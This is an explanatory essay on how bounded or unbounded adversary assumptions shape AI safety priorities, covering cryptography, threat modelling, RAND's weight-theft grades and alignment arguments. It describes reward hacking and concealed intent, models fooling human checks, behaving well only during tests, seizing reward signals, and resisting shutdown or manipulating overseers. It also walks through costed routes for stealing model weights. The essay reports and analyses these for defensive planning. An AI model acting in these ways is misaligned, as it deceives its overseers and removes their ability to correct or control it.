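# Choosing bounded or unbounded adversary assumptions when setting priorities for AI safety work

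## What an adversary assumption is and how it directs effort

In computer security, an adversary is a person, group, state or AI system that tries to make a defence fail. Anyone who designs a lock, a cipher or a content filter assumes something about this opponent, if only by default. An adversary assumption puts this in writing by stating how much computing power, money, time, skill and access the defender expects the opponent to have. AI safety, the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, borrows the idea from security. Staff and money are short and different opponents call for different work, so the assumption helps decide which work to do first.

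A bounded adversary has limits that the defender states in advance, while an unbounded adversary has none, so the defender plans as if someone will find and use every flaw. An effectively unbounded adversary falls between the two because it has limits, but they exceed what the defender can measure or withstand.

### Threat models and worst cases

The adversary assumption is part of a threat model, which states what the defender protects, from whom, and what that opponent wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing machine-learning systems against deliberate attack, divides a threat model into the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. If the system is a program that detects malicious software, the attacker's goal is to get a harmful file past it (tricking it into flagging a harmless file may gain the attacker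 nothing). The attacker might know the detector's every parameter, or only the verdicts it returns. The attacker can rewrite the file, but the rewritten file still has to do its damage.

Without a threat model, a claim of security is hard to test, because either no experiment could refute it or any trivial attack does. Carlini and colleagues also argue that some limit on the attacker is unavoidable. An unconstrained attacker could flip bits in the stored network or corrupt its data. An attacker who may alter a photograph without limit can turn a cat into a dog, and a classifier that then labels the result "dog" is correct. Researchers working on image classifiers therefore often use "bounded" narrowly, to mean that the attacker may change each pixel by at most a small amount $\epsilon$.

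This narrow case gives a clean statement of the difference between average-case and worst-case performance. Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ an input, $y$ the right answer, $L$ a measure of error and $D$ the distance between two inputs. Average-case error is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(f(x),y)\right]$$

and worst-case error within the bound is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')\leq\epsilon} L(f(x'),y)\right].$$

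The only change is the maximum, which means that for each ordinary input, an opponent picks the most damaging variation the bound allows. A bounded assumption can therefore still be strict, since the defender can assume the worst case within the bound.

The two quantities can differ enormously. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has slightly less than a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, and will probably report a perfect record. An attacker searches for the failing input instead of sampling at random, and can use it every time once it is found. The drawback of worst-case analysis is that testers usually can't compute the maximum exactly, so they approximate it by attacking the system as hard as they can.

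### Two ciphers, two assumptions

Cryptography has the sharpest contrast between the two kinds of adversary, because there the limits are numbers.

In 1949 the mathematician Claude Shannon asked in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* how secure a cipher could be against an enemy with "unlimited time and manpower". He defined perfect secrecy as the case where every possible message is as probable after the enemy intercepts the coded text as it was before. The smallest example has two messages, "yes" and "no", and two equally likely keys. One key turns "yes" into 0 and "no" into 1, and the other does the reverse. An enemy who intercepts a 0 learns nothing about the message, even with a bigger computer, because either message was equally likely to produce it.

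The one-time pad extends this to messages of any length. Sender and receiver share a random key as long as the message, combine the two digit by digit, and never reuse the key. Shannon also proved that perfect secrecy requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages. Any given message must be able to turn into any of the possible coded texts, each through a different key, and there are at least as many coded texts as messages. Protecting a gigabyte of arbitrary data therefore takes a gigabyte of key, which someone has to deliver safely beforehand. Shannon thought this worthwhile for correspondence between the highest levels of command, or where the possible messages are few, but saw the amount of key needed as the drawback for large systems.

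Ordinary encryption instead assumes that the attacker's computing power is bounded. A 128-bit key has $2^{128}$ possible values, about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. An attacker who tries $10^{18}$ keys a second needs about $10^{13}$ years to try them all, several hundred times the age of the universe. Unlimited computation would find the right key, so the cipher is safe only because the search takes too long. In exchange, a 16-byte key can protect a very large amount of traffic.

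A bound like this also helps engineers decide what to leave alone. In *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda argues that 128-bit keys will remain safe. Many people believe otherwise because a quantum method called Grover's algorithm can search $2^{128}$ keys in roughly $2^{64}$ steps. But those steps have to run one after another, and splitting the search among many machines loses much of the speedup. On generous assumptions about the hardware, breaking one key within ten years would take about 140 trillion quantum circuits running in parallel. Valsorda advises keeping the keys as they are and working on other kinds of encryption that quantum computers do threaten, because "resources are finite". A defender who assumes an adversary with unlimited computation can't reason this way, because that adversary could search through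 all the keys of any finite length.

### What "unbounded" can mean

An "unbounded" adversary can mean at least three different things: one with unlimited computation, one with unlimited knowledge of the defence, or one with unlimited skill in finding strategies. People arguing about AI safety misunderstand each other when they have different meanings in mind.

Unlimited computation is the sense in the cipher example, and protection against it is expensive.

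It is much easier to design for an adversary with unlimited knowledge of the system. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the whole system, so long as the key stays secret. Shannon also assumed that the enemy knows the system. He defended the assumption as pessimistic and hence safe, but realistic in the long run, because an enemy finds out sooner or later. Security engineers now call it Kerckhoffs's principle. It adds little difficulty because defenders only have to protect a key, which is short and which its owner can change in a moment, instead of a design that thousands of people use, which is hard to hide and slow to replace.

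Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning. They allow a defender to keep something secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. A hidden list of forbidden words would do badly on the second condition, because users can discover it by trial and error. They also want defenders to test against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack against it. They regard success against an attacker who is unaware of the defence as a bare minimum and no evidence that the defence will hold later.

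Unlimited skill is harder to define. The computer scientist Oded Goldreich (2019), in *On the Foundations of Cryptography*, holds that a designer should assume nothing about the adversary's strategy, because the adversary acts after the design is finished and will try something the designer never pictured. Goldreich thinks only assumptions about the adversary's computational ability are defensible. The standard definition of security likewise limits the adversary's computation but not its skill. It covers every attack that runs within a certain amount of computation, including attacks that nobody has invented. Princeton's lecture notes on computational security, *Lecture 3*, give examples of what the adversary might use, including a supercomputer, a purpose-built machine with biological parts, or the help of gifted mathematicians.

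However, as Goldreich openly acknowledges, proofs of this kind rest on the belief that certain problems are hard, and nobody has proved the hardness that cryptography needs. Such beliefs can turn out to be false. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-made proof against the exponential time hypothesis, a long-held belief about how hard a certain logic problem is. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the machine-checked version of the proof is strong enough to refute the hypothesis.

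Everyday ciphers lack even a security proof that rests on an assumption. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) protects much of the world's data, and decades of expert attacks on the full cipher have beaten plain guessing by only about two bits, a factor of four. That is evidence about the skill of the people who tried. Nasr and Carlini show in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* that a better idea can lower this kind of limit without a faster computer. They worked on a weakened AES with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. The best comparable attack, from 2013, took about $2^{99}$ operations. A language model, working autonomously, found a way to cut this to between $2^{89.3}$ and $2^{91.4}$, roughly 200 to 800 times less work. The attack is still far too large for anyone to run, and it does not reach the full ten rounds.

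The one-time pad, properly used, keeps messages secret even from an adversary with full knowledge of its design, unlimited computing power and unlimited skill. AES also withstands full knowledge of its design, but unlimited computing power would break it. Nobody knows how it would fare against unlimited skill on ordinary computers. AI raises a similar uncertainty about skill. No AI system will have infinite computing power, but a very capable one might find strategies that its developers never considered, and researchers disagree about whether to plan for it as an unbounded adversary.

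### The adversaries in AI safety

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI and sorts the risks partly by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse, the adversary is a user who asks the model for help with, say, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer can train the model to refuse, run classifiers that watch for dangerous requests, and restrict risky capabilities to vetted users. These adversaries range from amateurs to state agencies, and the research organisation RAND divides that range into five grades.

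Model theft is a different problem because a thief with the weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model work, can run the model on other machines, where the developer's classifiers and account checks no longer apply. Weights are also a poor secret because a developer can't replace them the way one changes a password. Shah and colleagues therefore treat theft as a security engineering problem and aim, among other things, to reduce the number of people who can access the weights without anyone else's approval.

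The third adversary is the model. Shah and colleagues call it misalignment when an AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, for instance by giving answers that pass human checks although it has the information to tell that they are wrong. They use "knowingly" very broadly, to include biases a model has picked up in training. One of their defences treats the model as an untrusted insider, like an employee who might be working for someone else, and relies on monitoring and limited permissions. The categories can overlap, since a misaligned model might recruit a human criminal to help it copy out its weights.

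Some failures involve no adversary. For example, an AI agent that runs a power grid might overload a line because it has no record that the line needs maintenance. Shah and colleagues expect most of the protection against such mistakes to come from ordinary safety engineering, including testing.

The training process also counts as an adversary, although it has no intentions. Developers rarely have a direct measure of what they want from a model, so they reward a stand-in for it, and training strengthens whatever scores well. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a cleaning robot that earns reward for each mess it clears up, and so makes more messes. This is usually called reward hacking. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) describes it as typically a blind optimisation process, in which the model is unaware that it is departing from what people expect. *Cheap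 Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) puts it more strongly: "The training signal itself acts as the adversary." Its example is a model that has learned from human ratings to be agreeable, and so goes along with ambiguous requests that it should question.

*Reward Under Attack* (2026) measured the effect on process reward models, which grade each step of another model's reasoning. Models trained against these graders reached near-perfect scores while their true accuracy stagnated, and a measurable part of the gain came from stylistic tricks. Average-case testing of a grader misleads because a grader can be right about nearly all ordinary answers and still have a few blind spots, and training pushes the model towards them. Training is limited by factors such as its budget, and it can exploit only the signals that feed into the reward. But it may also help create a deliberate adversary. According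 to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, training on harmless-looking shortcuts can teach a model to treat its evaluator as separate from the task, which can lead to worse behaviour, including concealing its intent.

Defending against one of these adversaries can help another. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes this concern for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. If alignment methods produce a system that reliably follows instructions but do not make it robust against people who give it harmful instructions, its obedience makes misuse possible. A team that thinks only about a rebellious model will count that obedience as a success and miss the vulnerability that a team worried about criminals would see.

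### One assumption, changed

A short passage in Google DeepMind's plan shows how an adversary assumption directs the work. Shah and colleagues see no fundamental barrier that would stop AI at human level, but they assume that capabilities will grow without large sudden jumps relative to the computing power and research effort that go in. They therefore conclude that their approach "does not need to be robust to arbitrarily capable AI systems". It has to handle the capabilities that could plausibly arise over the next several increases in scale, and it leaves the new risks from superintelligence for later. So they favour methods that fit into today's training pipelines, test them on real models, and expect to correct them as the models improve. They acknowledge that other approaches might offer more general theoretical guarantees, but doubt they would be ready in time.

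If that bound is removed while the staff, budget and current model stay the same, passing a test no longer counts for much, because a model of unlimited skill could recognise the test and behave well until it was over. The theoretical guarantees that looked too slow become the main project, and if they can't be ready in time, the remaining option is not to build the system. Most of the first team's experiments would drop off the list. Shah and colleagues acknowledge how much depends on their choice. If AI did leap in a single step from chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, they think it very likely that they would have missed some major problem.

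## Write the threat model and grade the attackers

Google DeepMind's plan sets one bound on the adversary for a whole research programme. A team protecting a single system has to be more specific. It names the asset it wants to protect, then works out who might attack it, what each attacker wants and which routes they could take. At an AI company, the asset could be the weights of its newest model. A rival firm might want them to save the cost of training, a criminal gang might want a ransom, and a foreign intelligence service might want the model's abilities. They could use a stolen password, a bribed engineer or a break-in at the data centre.

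In *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) argues that "security" has no meaning without answers to questions such as "Secure from whom?" and "Secure for how long?" Some engineering methods start with everything that could go wrong, whoever the attacker is, while others start with the attackers and grade them.

### Four questions and six threats

The security consultant Adam Shostack, who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, organises threat modelling around four questions:

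1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good job?

Shostack (2024) explains the wording of each question in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*. "Working on" keeps the team's attention on the part it can still change easily, whereas "building" would include everything it has already finished. People who know no security jargon can answer "What can go wrong?" The third question avoids the word "fix" because a team can also remove the risky feature, accept the risk or transfer it to someone else. For instance, a team might decide not to collect pictures of identity documents at sign-up, because it would otherwise have to protect data it never uses again.

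None of the four questions mentions an attacker. A team can list what might go wrong without deciding who would do it, then consider attackers when it decides what to fund. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Focus on high priority threats* recommends separating these steps. Teams that rank threats too early tend to pick the ones that come to mind first, stop after finding a few serious ones, and never return to the rest. As an example, the post says that much academic work on language model security has concentrated on model theft. Theft is a priority for the companies that make the models, but perhaps a less important problem than a model that helps someone plan a mass shooting.

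STRIDE is a checklist for the second question. It comes from Microsoft, where *The Threats To Our Products* recommended it to every product team. The name is an acronym for six kinds of threat, each a threat to a property that a secure system should have. The examples here come from an imaginary AI company.

| Threat | Property it attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | An outsider logs in as a researcher |
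| Tampering | Integrity | Someone alters the training data |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | An employee copies files and can plausibly deny it |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A thief copies the weights |
| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of requests takes the model offline |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | An ordinary user gains an administrator's powers |

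*Threat Modeling*, by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, explains how to apply it. A team draws a diagram of the system, showing its data stores, the flows between them, the programs that handle the data and the outside parties. It marks the trust boundaries, where data passes between parts the team trusts and parts it doesn't. Then it goes through the diagram piece by piece. Programs are open to all six threats, stores and flows to tampering, disclosure and denial of service, and outside parties to spoofing and repudiation.

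Their worked example is a fictional company that collects accounts from its salespeople's laptops into a database. The first diagram shows data going into the database but nobody reading it, so it has left someone out. Whoever reads the database could also leak it. The same check on a store of model weights might turn up the engineers who load them to test a faster version.

Another data flow in the example runs entirely between trusted parts of the system. A strict theorist would ignore it, while a practitioner would reply that anything can fail. Hernan and colleagues sympathise with both views. They recommend that the team spend more time on the data that crosses the internet, but note that the internal flow still carries some risk.

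STRIDE can't prove that a system is secure. Parts that are safe alone may be unsafe together, because joining them often breaks an assumption that one of them relied on, such as never being on the internet. The categories also overlap, and Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* notes that an attacker who gains extra privileges may use them to tamper with data. The bigger gap for setting priorities is that STRIDE doesn't distinguish attackers by capability, so the entry "a thief copies the weights" is the same whether the thief is a student or an intelligence service.

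### A small attack tree

An attack tree puts the attacker's goal at the top, and the ways of reaching it branch out below. Some branches are alternatives, so the attacker needs only one of them. Others are steps, all of which the attacker has to complete. If each step has a cost, a route costs the sum of its steps, and the goal costs as much as the cheapest route.

Suppose an attacker wants a usable copy of a model's weights and has three ways to get it: hacking in from outside, copying the files with an insider's help, or taking the drives out of the data centre. The table gives invented costs, in thousands of dollars, for a criminal gang, an employee who already has access to the weights, and a state intelligence service.

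| | Criminal gang | Employee with access | Intelligence service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trick someone out of a login | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Get from the login to the weight servers | 250 | 250 | 5 |
| Send the files out unnoticed | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| **Hacking in, total** | **300** | **290** | **55** |
| Win over someone with access | 500 | 0 | 300 |
| Carry the files out unnoticed | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| **Using an insider, total** | **520** | **20** | **320** |
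| Get into the data centre and take the drives | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Break the drives' encryption | 2,000 | 2,000 | 500 |
| **Taking the drives, total** | **2,200** | **2,200** | **600** |

The gang's cheapest option is to hack in, which costs $300,000. Most of that pays for a zero-day, a software flaw that its maker doesn't yet know about. The intelligence service also hacks in, but spends only $55,000 because it already has zero-days. The employee copies the files for $20,000. If the company's threat model covers only outsiders, the company will work on securing its network and miss the cheapest theft, which doesn't require breaking in.

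The tree also helps to compare defences. Suppose the company strips down the software around the weight servers, so that anyone who hacks in needs a second zero-day. Hacking now costs the gang $550,000, but bribery costs $520,000, so the gang switches to bribery. The change has raised the cost of the cheapest attack by $220,000 for the gang and $5,000 for the intelligence service, but has not raised it for the employee.

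Suppose it instead limits how fast data can leave the servers, and this adds $400,000 to the cost of getting the files out by either of the first two routes. The cheapest theft then costs all three attackers $400,000 more. Few employees could afford that on their own, but a well-funded gang could, and a state could easily.

Schneier's example is a safe whose owner is open to bribes. Without special equipment, the cheapest way to open it is a $20,000 bribe. Paying the owner more might raise the bribe to $80,000, but the safe would then cost only $60,000 to open, because hiring thugs to threaten the owner would be cheaper. He makes a similar point about PGP, an email encryption program whose users worry about the length of its keys. He compares lengthening the key to planting one enormous stake in the ground and hoping the enemy runs into it, since an attacker can read the messages much more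 easily by recording what the victim types.

Assuming a bounded adversary removes branches from the attack tree. In Schneier's example, the owner of a safe with contents worth $100,000 can ignore every attack that costs more than that. This works better for thieves who want a profit than for an intelligence service that doesn't plan to sell what it takes. Attackers are also limited by what they are willing to do. Organised criminals will risk prison and terrorists may be willing to die, but bored graduate students who study a system for its flaws will rarely try blackmail.

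Every possible route costs an unbounded adversary nothing, so the defender can't use the tree to rank routes by cost. The defender can only use Schneier's simpler version of the tree, which marks each step as possible or impossible. To be safe, the defender has to make at least one step on every route impossible.

The costs depend on who is attacking. O'Reilly's *An Alternative* points out that estimates often assume an attacker who hires others for each task, while a skilled attacker mainly spends time. It recommends modelling as many types of attacker as seem realistic. A tree includes only the routes that somebody thought of, so Schneier suggests passing it to another person to add more, and repeating this over several months if necessary.

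### Capability, intent and targeting

The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30), from the US standards agency NIST, grades attackers on three scales, each running from very low to very high. The scales cover more than the attackers' means.

- **Capability** covers expertise, resources and opportunities. At the bottom, an adversary has very little of any of these to support even one successful attack. At the top, it can create its own openings for continuous and coordinated attacks.
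- **Intent** covers what the adversary wants and how much it cares about staying hidden. At the bottom it wants to disrupt or deface something and doesn't mind if anyone notices. In the middle it wants particular sensitive information and tries to avoid detection. At the top it wants to cripple or destroy a core function, and hides its methods only as far as its plan requires.
- **Targeting** covers how closely it has picked its victim. At the bottom it may have nobody in particular in mind. At the top it studies specific employees, suppliers and partner organisations.

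Grading attackers' capability separately from their interest in the target prevents the common mistake of automatically treating the most capable adversary as the most pressing. A company may have less to fear from an intelligence service with no interest in it than from a mediocre gang that has spent months studying its staff.

NIST uses the scales to estimate how likely an adversary is to begin an attack. It does not expect an attack from adversaries who lack the capability and know it, who doubt that the attack would get them what they want, or who aren't targeting the defender. The defender separately estimates how likely an attack, once begun, is to do harm, then combines the two likelihoods. NIST leaves the rule for combining them open, so the defender may take the higher figure, the lower one or a weighted average. The defender may also drop the first estimate and assume that adversaries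 will launch any attack that could do harm, which is a worst-case assumption about intent and targeting. NIST says the choice depends on the defender's attitude to risk and uncertainty, and wants the defender to state which rule it used.

The gang's move from hacking to bribery is an example of what NIST calls threat shifting. Adversaries who see a safeguard may change their timing, target or method to get around it, so a grade from before the safeguard was added may no longer be accurate.

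### RAND's five grades

RAND (2024) made a single scale, rather than three, specifically for grading attackers who try to steal model weights. The scale, called operational capacity (OC), combines skill, staff, time, money and existing infrastructure. Each grade has a matching security level (SL), the defence that should withstand attackers of that grade.

| Grade | People | Time | Budget | Matching defence |
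|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One, with some professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 can likely stop amateur attempts |
| OC2, opportunistic professionals | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 can likely stop most of these efforts |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 can likely stop syndicates or insiders |
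| OC4, standard operations by leading state-level institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | SL4 can likely stop most of these operations |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 could plausibly claim to stop most of these operations |

The grades also differ in the resources attackers start with. An OC1 attacker has no infrastructure, while an OC3 group has a lot. OC4 and OC5 attackers have the resources of a state, including legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. The top budget is a million times the bottom one, though even a small budget can buy a $180 USB cable that, according to RAND, can give an attacker full remote control of a device. RAND also claims less for the top level of defence, saying that SL1 to SL4 "can likely" stop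 their attackers but SL5 only "could plausibly be claimed" to.

To work out what each grade of attacker can do, RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six worked on information security for governments, six worked in the security industry, and six were independent AI experts or specialists in insider threats. From these interviews and published sources, RAND compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. The vectors range from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the site. RAND included a vector if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought the vector was new but likely, or if several experts testified to cases that were not public.

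The experts then scored how feasible each vector is for each grade, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A score is the rough chance that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with only widely available protection. It accounts for whether the attacker would be willing to try, given the cost and risk. If many groups try, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher. RAND showed the experts draft scores, collected objections and held workshops where they could argue in person. Many of their answers were ranges or comments, so the final scores roughly reflect the middle of their opinions and are not calculated averages. RAND threw out claims that contradicted known cases.

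These scores help decide which security level a defence goes into. A defence against a vector generally goes into the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on it, and each level includes all the measures from the levels below. SL1 has basics such as multifactor authentication. At SL3 staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and SL4 adds hardware limits on how fast data can leave. At SL5 the weights stay on a completely isolated network except when in production use. SL3 has two independent layers of security, SL4 has four, and SL5 has eight.

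Eight of the 38 vectors scored 1 for OC1, OC2 and OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5. A company that plans only for criminals and insiders can therefore leave out the measures against those eight, which it would need if it planned for states.

Unfortunately, the scores are least certain for OC4 and OC5, where that choice is hardest. The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3. They also largely agreed about ordinary hacking, but gave very different answers about physical access, spies and compromised suppliers, methods that academics study less and fewer attackers use. Some thought SL3 would hold against everyone, including states, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

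If RAND is wrong, it expects to have underestimated the threat, partly because of how analysts estimate cost. They might put the cost of buying or developing a zero-day in the Chrome browser at $500,000, but a state that has already developed one can reuse it at very little extra cost. This is why the intelligence service in the attack tree pays $5,000 for a step that costs the gang $250,000. Counts of publicly known attacks will also be too low. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

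One drawback of the single scale is that it groups attackers with different strengths. OC3 includes both a ten-person crime syndicate, which has money, and a disgruntled employee, who has access. RAND groups them because defending against either takes a similar level of investment, but it acknowledges that the defensive measures only partly overlap, so SL3 includes both sets. The grades also depend on the number of people and months, so a tool that lets one person do the work of ten would move that person up the scale with no change in headcount.

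### The same attackers, a different asset

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, apply RAND's attacker grades to another asset, algorithmic insights. These are techniques or design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as a new way to train them. The researchers consulted 20 experts, kept OC1 to OC5 unchanged and defined five matching insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5.

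Model weights are very large files that a company can keep on a few servers, whereas an insight may fit into a sentence and also exists in code, documents and researchers' heads. Six of the 44 attack vectors on the new list are specific to insights, including risks from former employees, coaxing a researcher into talking, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts rated several vectors, including exposed passwords and badly configured systems, as feasible even for OC1 attackers because they depend on the defender's mistakes rather than the attacker's skill.

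Protection against states is correspondingly harsh. The main principle is to divide knowledge so that few people hold all of it. ISL5 bans remote work on the protected insights, restricts travel and includes living quarters on site. A company can choose different levels for its weights and its insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 because it thinks adversaries are more likely to go after the weights.

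Stolen weights are also easier to use than a stolen training method. A thief can use the weights almost at once, but the method is worth much less to someone without the computers, data and engineers to apply it. That person could still sell it to someone who has them. An amateur may therefore be able to steal a training method but do little direct harm with it, and a grade based only on the theft would not reflect this.

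### Are the middle grades worth having?

The computer scientist James Mickens, then a researcher at Microsoft, thought that threat models had become far too elaborate. In *This World of Ours*, Mickens (2014) jokes that "you're either dealing with Mossad or not-Mossad", Mossad being Israel's foreign intelligence service. He argues that a good password and some care with suspicious emails will probably protect you from anyone else, but that nothing will stop Mossad, not even encrypted web pages. He wanted researchers to spend less time on exotic attacks and more on helping people choose good passwords.

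As advice on priorities, the joke divides attackers into two grades and gives no reason to spend anything on defending against the upper one. Some of RAND's experts nearly agreed about the strongest attackers. RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. It was a little more hopeful in later work. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a way to run models in a data center that could be built today with proven technology. The data center would have limited connectivity and fixed software, which rules out many ordinary uses.

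Mickens's joke works less well for attacks below the top grade. RAND grades operations rather than actors, so the same intelligence service can appear at two grades. The most capable states can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but they run OC5 operations against only a handful of targets. A company that can stop most OC4 operations is therefore much better protected against states, even if it would lose to one that made it a top priority. Even Mickens's own table of threats includes three kinds of adversary, a former partner, organised criminals and Mossad, and the criminals call for more caution than the former partner does.

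RAND also has a practical argument for intermediate grades. AI developers' voluntary safety policies tie stronger protection to more capable models, and often name the attackers that a model should withstand, so they need grades between attackers that good passwords will stop and attackers that nothing will stop. Costs also rise steeply from level to level, and RAND generally advises organisations to get one level working well before they pay for the next. Mickens was writing about one person's email, and most people can't buy anything between a strong password and the extreme measures he suggests for hiding from Mossad. An AI company can, so for model weights RAND has the better case.

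### When a stronger attacker reverses the answer

RAND's grades build on one another, so an organisation that defends against OC4 has also covered OC1 to OC3. If it overestimates its attackers, it wastes money and effort but is still protected against weaker ones. In decisions about who should have access to AI, preparing for stronger attackers doesn't always protect against weaker ones.

In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo (2024) uses biological weapons as an example. The usual worry is that a developer releases a model for anyone to download and terrorists use it to build a weapon, which is a reason to keep the model closed. But Ngo thinks that military programmes probably build most of the worst biological weapons. States with such programmes would have capable AI anyway, so keeping the model closed would not stop them, and it might deprive defenders of a useful tool. If states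 are the assumed adversary, the argument could favour more open release instead.

The reversal depends on these states having equally useful models anyway, and on open models helping defenders enough to matter. Ngo asserts both claims but doesn't demonstrate them. Because terrorists and states both exist, a developer has to estimate how much harm open release would add through terrorists and how much it would prevent by helping people defend against states. If the developer plans only for the most capable adversary, it may release the model and give terrorists a capability they couldn't have got otherwise.

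## Decide whether any limit on the adversary can be trusted

The highest grade of attacker on RAND's scale has a thousand people and a billion dollars. A defender may be unable to stop that attacker but can say how large it is. A highly capable AI has no obvious place on the scale, because its main advantage would be skill, and nobody knows how to set an upper limit on the skill of a system that doesn't exist yet. Some researchers conclude that developers should plan as if there were no limit. Others think that assuming no limit is a useful way to check designs, but that this conclusion mistakes it for a forecast of what AI will do.

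### The argument for trusting no limit

The best-known version of the argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It needs three premises: the AI searches for ways to reach its goal, the goal conflicts with ours, and the search finds flaws that we missed.

MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue by Yudkowsky, gives an extreme example of Carlini and colleagues' point that attackers search for failures that random testing misses. In a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, perhaps only one input in $10^{2300}$ causes misbehaviour. Testing a billion random inputs a second wouldn't find one before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the program and looks for one may well find it. Yudkowsky adds that any process that systematically favours certain outcomes, even without hostile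 intent, can push a system into states that its designers never imagined.

Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, from an online collection of articles on AI alignment, gives an example that involves no hostility. AIXI is a mathematical design for an agent that maximises a reward signal. Its inventor, Marcus Hutter, imagined that the programmers would control the signal and so train the agent to do what they wanted. His student Nick Hay pointed out that the agent could get more reward by seizing the signal from the programmers. This behaviour would follow from the agent's design rather than from a malfunction.

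The most disputed premise is that the AI's goal conflicts with ours. Arbital accepts that if everything goes right, the AI is not an adversary. There is still reason to expect conflict, because almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to avoid being switched off. A robot told to fetch coffee, for example, can't do so if it is off. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* describes how attempts to patch this can fail. If designers make the AI want a shutdown button to exist, it has a reason to stop people from pressing it. If they make it want the button pressed whenever people want that, it has a reason to change what people want. If they make it want to shut down on command, it may first build a second agent to get the coffee.

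This reasoning applies to an AI that pursues its goal single-mindedly, and today's training methods may or may not produce one. A commenter on Arbital's page finds it easy to defend the weak claim that if you build something to maximise a quantity, you should assume it might do so very well. The commenter finds it much more speculative to claim that using gradient descent to do anything impressive may produce a malicious superintelligence. Gradient descent is the standard training method, which adjusts a model's internal numbers a little at a time to improve its score. The reply was that evolution also improves things step by step, and it produced humans, who care about much besides leaving descendants. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* discusses the related worry that training will leave AI systems with strange, inhuman drives. The essay takes this worry seriously but treats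 it as less alarming than Yudkowsky does.

Arbital uses the example of a password-protected machine to show how a search can find flaws that are missing from a list. The machine performs a dangerous action only after someone enters the right password. Its builder proves mathematically that it can answer only "Yep" or "Nope", inspects every transistor, and locks it in a fortress behind twelve keys. The machine probably still leaks the password. It compares each guess with the stored password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so it takes very slightly longer to reject a guess whose first character is right. An attacker can time the refusals to find the first character, then each of the others in turn. If the password has 20 characters and each could be any of 95, this takes at most 1,900 different guesses, each repeated often enough to average out the noise in the timing.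 Trying every password would take more than $10^{39}$ guesses. The builder's proof was correct, but it didn't cover how long the machine takes to answer.

Human attackers discovered this trick, and defenders have learned to prevent it. Arbital's concern is an adversary that surpasses us as much as we surpass mice, and nobody would have had a chance to learn its tricks. According to Arbital, reliable security against such an adversary is unobtainable, and even people who had it could hardly know that they did.

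The long record of computer security supports the third premise, but missing some flaws does not mean that no limit can ever be trusted. For example, a properly used one-time pad has no flaw for a cleverer codebreaker to find. Most of the argument depends on the conflict of goals, because an AI without a conflicting goal has no reason of its own to look for our mistakes.

### Remove the guess instead of improving it

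Yudkowsky advises designing a system so that its safety doesn't depend on a guess about the adversary. In MIRI's dialogue he contrasts this with "ordinary paranoia", imagining attacks and blocking them one by one. A programmer worried that someone will read the users' password file might hide it in a special part of the disk, then encrypt it and hide the key somewhere else. They could then encrypt that key too, ending up with seven keys in seven places. But anyone who can read the disk well enough to get the first key can probably get the rest, and the extra code may contain the bug that lets them in.

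The better solution is to store only a hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute from the password but very hard to reverse. At login, the computer hashes whatever the user types and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who reads the whole file still doesn't have a password to type in. Security no longer depends on keeping the file secret, though a careful engineer would protect it as well, in case the hash turns out to be weak.

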